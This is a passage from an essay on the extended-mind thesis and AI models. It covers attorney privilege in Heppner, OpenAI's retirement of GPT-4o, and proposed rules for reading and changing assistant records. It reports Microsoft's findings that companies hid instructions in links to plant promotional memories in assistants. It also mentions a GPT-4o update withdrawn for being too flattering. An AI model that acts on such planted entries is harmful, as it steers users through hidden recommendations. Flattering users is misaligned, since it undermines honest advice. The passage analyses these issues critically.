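Curl and Kshirsagar accept the result in *Heppner* but think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude wasn't a lawyer. Many cloud services have terms like Anthropic's, and lawyers can keep privileged documents on them without losing the privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar worry about a defendant who uses an AI translator to talk to her lawyer because she can't afford an interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour. Rakoff's point about training is also weaker than it sounds, because the version of Anthropic's privacy policy he cites ruled out training on users' conversations except in particular cases, such as those flagged for safety review.

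Other courts have been more protective. On the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan held that the work product doctrine covered the ChatGPT conversations of a litigant who had no lawyer. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court later protected a party's use of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that *Heppner* leaves open, including whether privilege would cover a client's use of AI on her lawyer's instructions, or the use of a tool that isn't open to the public. Courts can answer all of these questions by looking at what the lawyer did and what the provider promised, without deciding whether the assistant is part of the client's mind.

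### When a provider changes the model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when it said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share amounts to hundreds of thousands of people.

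The protests don't show that GPT-4o was part of anyone's mind. Some people said they had lost a friend, which suggests they thought of it as someone else. Others complained that their ways of writing or working no longer produced good results. This fits losing an extended skill better, but it also fits losing a favourite tool.

A new model needn't affect an extended belief, such as where a user's sister lives, because the assistant stores the address separately and the new model can usually retrieve it. Skills are more vulnerable, because the user has adapted to the old model. Suppose a translator has learned which passages the old model tends to get wrong. After an update, she may correct sentences that were fine and overlook new errors. Carter and Palermos expect that people who lose closely integrated devices will need "technotherapy" to help person and device work together again. For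 most users of assistants, a few weeks of practice would probably be enough.

Some changes help the user. Suppose a friend notices that Twin Otto's notebook lists the museum on 51st Street, and corrects it to 53rd without telling him. On Clark and Chalmers's account, the friend has replaced one of Twin Otto's beliefs. Twin Otto would probably be grateful, though he might still want to know that someone had changed his notebook.

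Providers make corrections of this kind for all their users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. If changing an assistant required the same consent as brain surgery, OpenAI would have needed each user's permission to reverse the update. It would also have needed their permission to release the update in the first place, which is the best argument for requiring some kind of consent.

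### Does Otto believe what a tamperer wrote?

Clark and Chalmers asked in 1998 whether Otto believes what someone else has secretly written in his notebook, and didn't answer. If their conditions for belief don't include past endorsement, he does, because he will find the planted entry as easily as any other and accept it just as readily. If past endorsement is required, he doesn't, because he never accepted the entry.

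The second answer fits Inga better. If someone gave her a false memory of the museum's address, we would say that person had made her believe it. The tamperer has wronged Otto in much the same way. A forged entry is harder for him to doubt than a lie someone tells him, because it looks like something he has already decided to trust.

Companies now try something similar with assistants. Microsoft's report on AI recommendation poisoning (2026) describes 50 attempts by 31 companies, found over 60 days, to plant promotional content in assistants' memories. The companies, real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, hid instructions behind helpful-looking buttons and links so that a user's assistant might remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, and the effects varied between assistants and over time. Its researchers warn that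 users may not realise their assistant's memory has been altered or know how to check.

A planted memory of this kind differs from a forged line in Otto's notebook because the user normally never reads it. It affects what the assistant recommends, and she forms a belief when she accepts the recommendation. Planting it is closer to bribing her secretary than to altering her memory. Both would harm her, but the planted entry may harm her more, because it can influence many answers without appearing in any of them.

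Tampering also gives users a reason to want some inspection. Microsoft found these attempts by examining links in email traffic. It advises people to review their assistants' memories and delete anything suspicious, but someone who trusts her assistant as Otto trusts his notebook is unlikely to do that regularly. Her provider could scan the assistant's memories for planted entries, unless strict privacy rules stopped it from reading them. Software on her own device might be able to scan them without showing them to anyone.

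### How much protection?

Giving an assistant the full protection given to the mind itself is most attractive for people like Otto. Carter and Palermos mention patients with dementia or brain damage who use their phones as a substitute for memory. Losing the contents could be devastating for them. But full protection would block warrants, and might also block urgent corrections and scans for tampering. It would also be hard to administer. To qualify, a user would have to prove how often she consults the assistant and how readily she accepts its answers, and the best evidence is in the logs she wants to keep private.

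A related proposal is that the law should treat data recorded from people's brains as a body organ. *Is Your Neural Data Part of Your Mind?* (2022) questions the proposal's conceptual and legal basis. The case for treating an assistant's memory as an organ is even weaker, because that memory is further from the body than a brain recording is.

Ordinary data protection avoids these problems. In Europe, it gives people rights to see, correct and delete information about themselves, however much or little they rely on it. But its extra protections depend on what the information is about, such as health or religion, so a museum's address gets none, even though Otto needs that address more than most people need their medical records. Data protection also barely covers the switch to a new model that handles the same data differently.

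How much protection an assistant gets should depend on what it does for the person, and the rules for reading it should be separate from the rules for changing it. This approach keeps Clark and Chalmers's idea that a thing's role matters more than its location, but doesn't require a court to decide what counts as part of a person's mind. The table shows one way to do this.

| What the assistant does | Who may read the records | Who may change it |
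|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own notes | The user, or police with a warrant for specific material | Only the user, who can always export a copy |
| Helps her think something through | Software may screen for serious danger, and staff may read what it flags | The provider, with notice and a period in which the old model stays available |
| Gives her advice | Auditors may also read samples from users who agree | The provider, which should correct errors quickly and announce important changes |
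| Acts for her | The people affected may also see a record of the actions that concern them | The provider may stop it at once if it is causing harm |

Under these rules, a banned user would lose the assistant but keep her notes. OpenAI could have withdrawn the flattering update immediately, but would have had to give notice before retiring GPT-4o. A company that planted an entry in someone's memory would be in the wrong whether or not the entry counted as that person's belief.

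The main difficulty is that one conversation can do all four things. A user may ask for her sister's address, wonder aloud whether to lend her sister money, take the assistant's advice and have it send the payment. The provider can keep the address and the payment record in separate places with separate rules, but it can't easily separate her thinking from the advice. The stricter rule should apply to both by default, and an auditor who wants to read the advice should ask her first.
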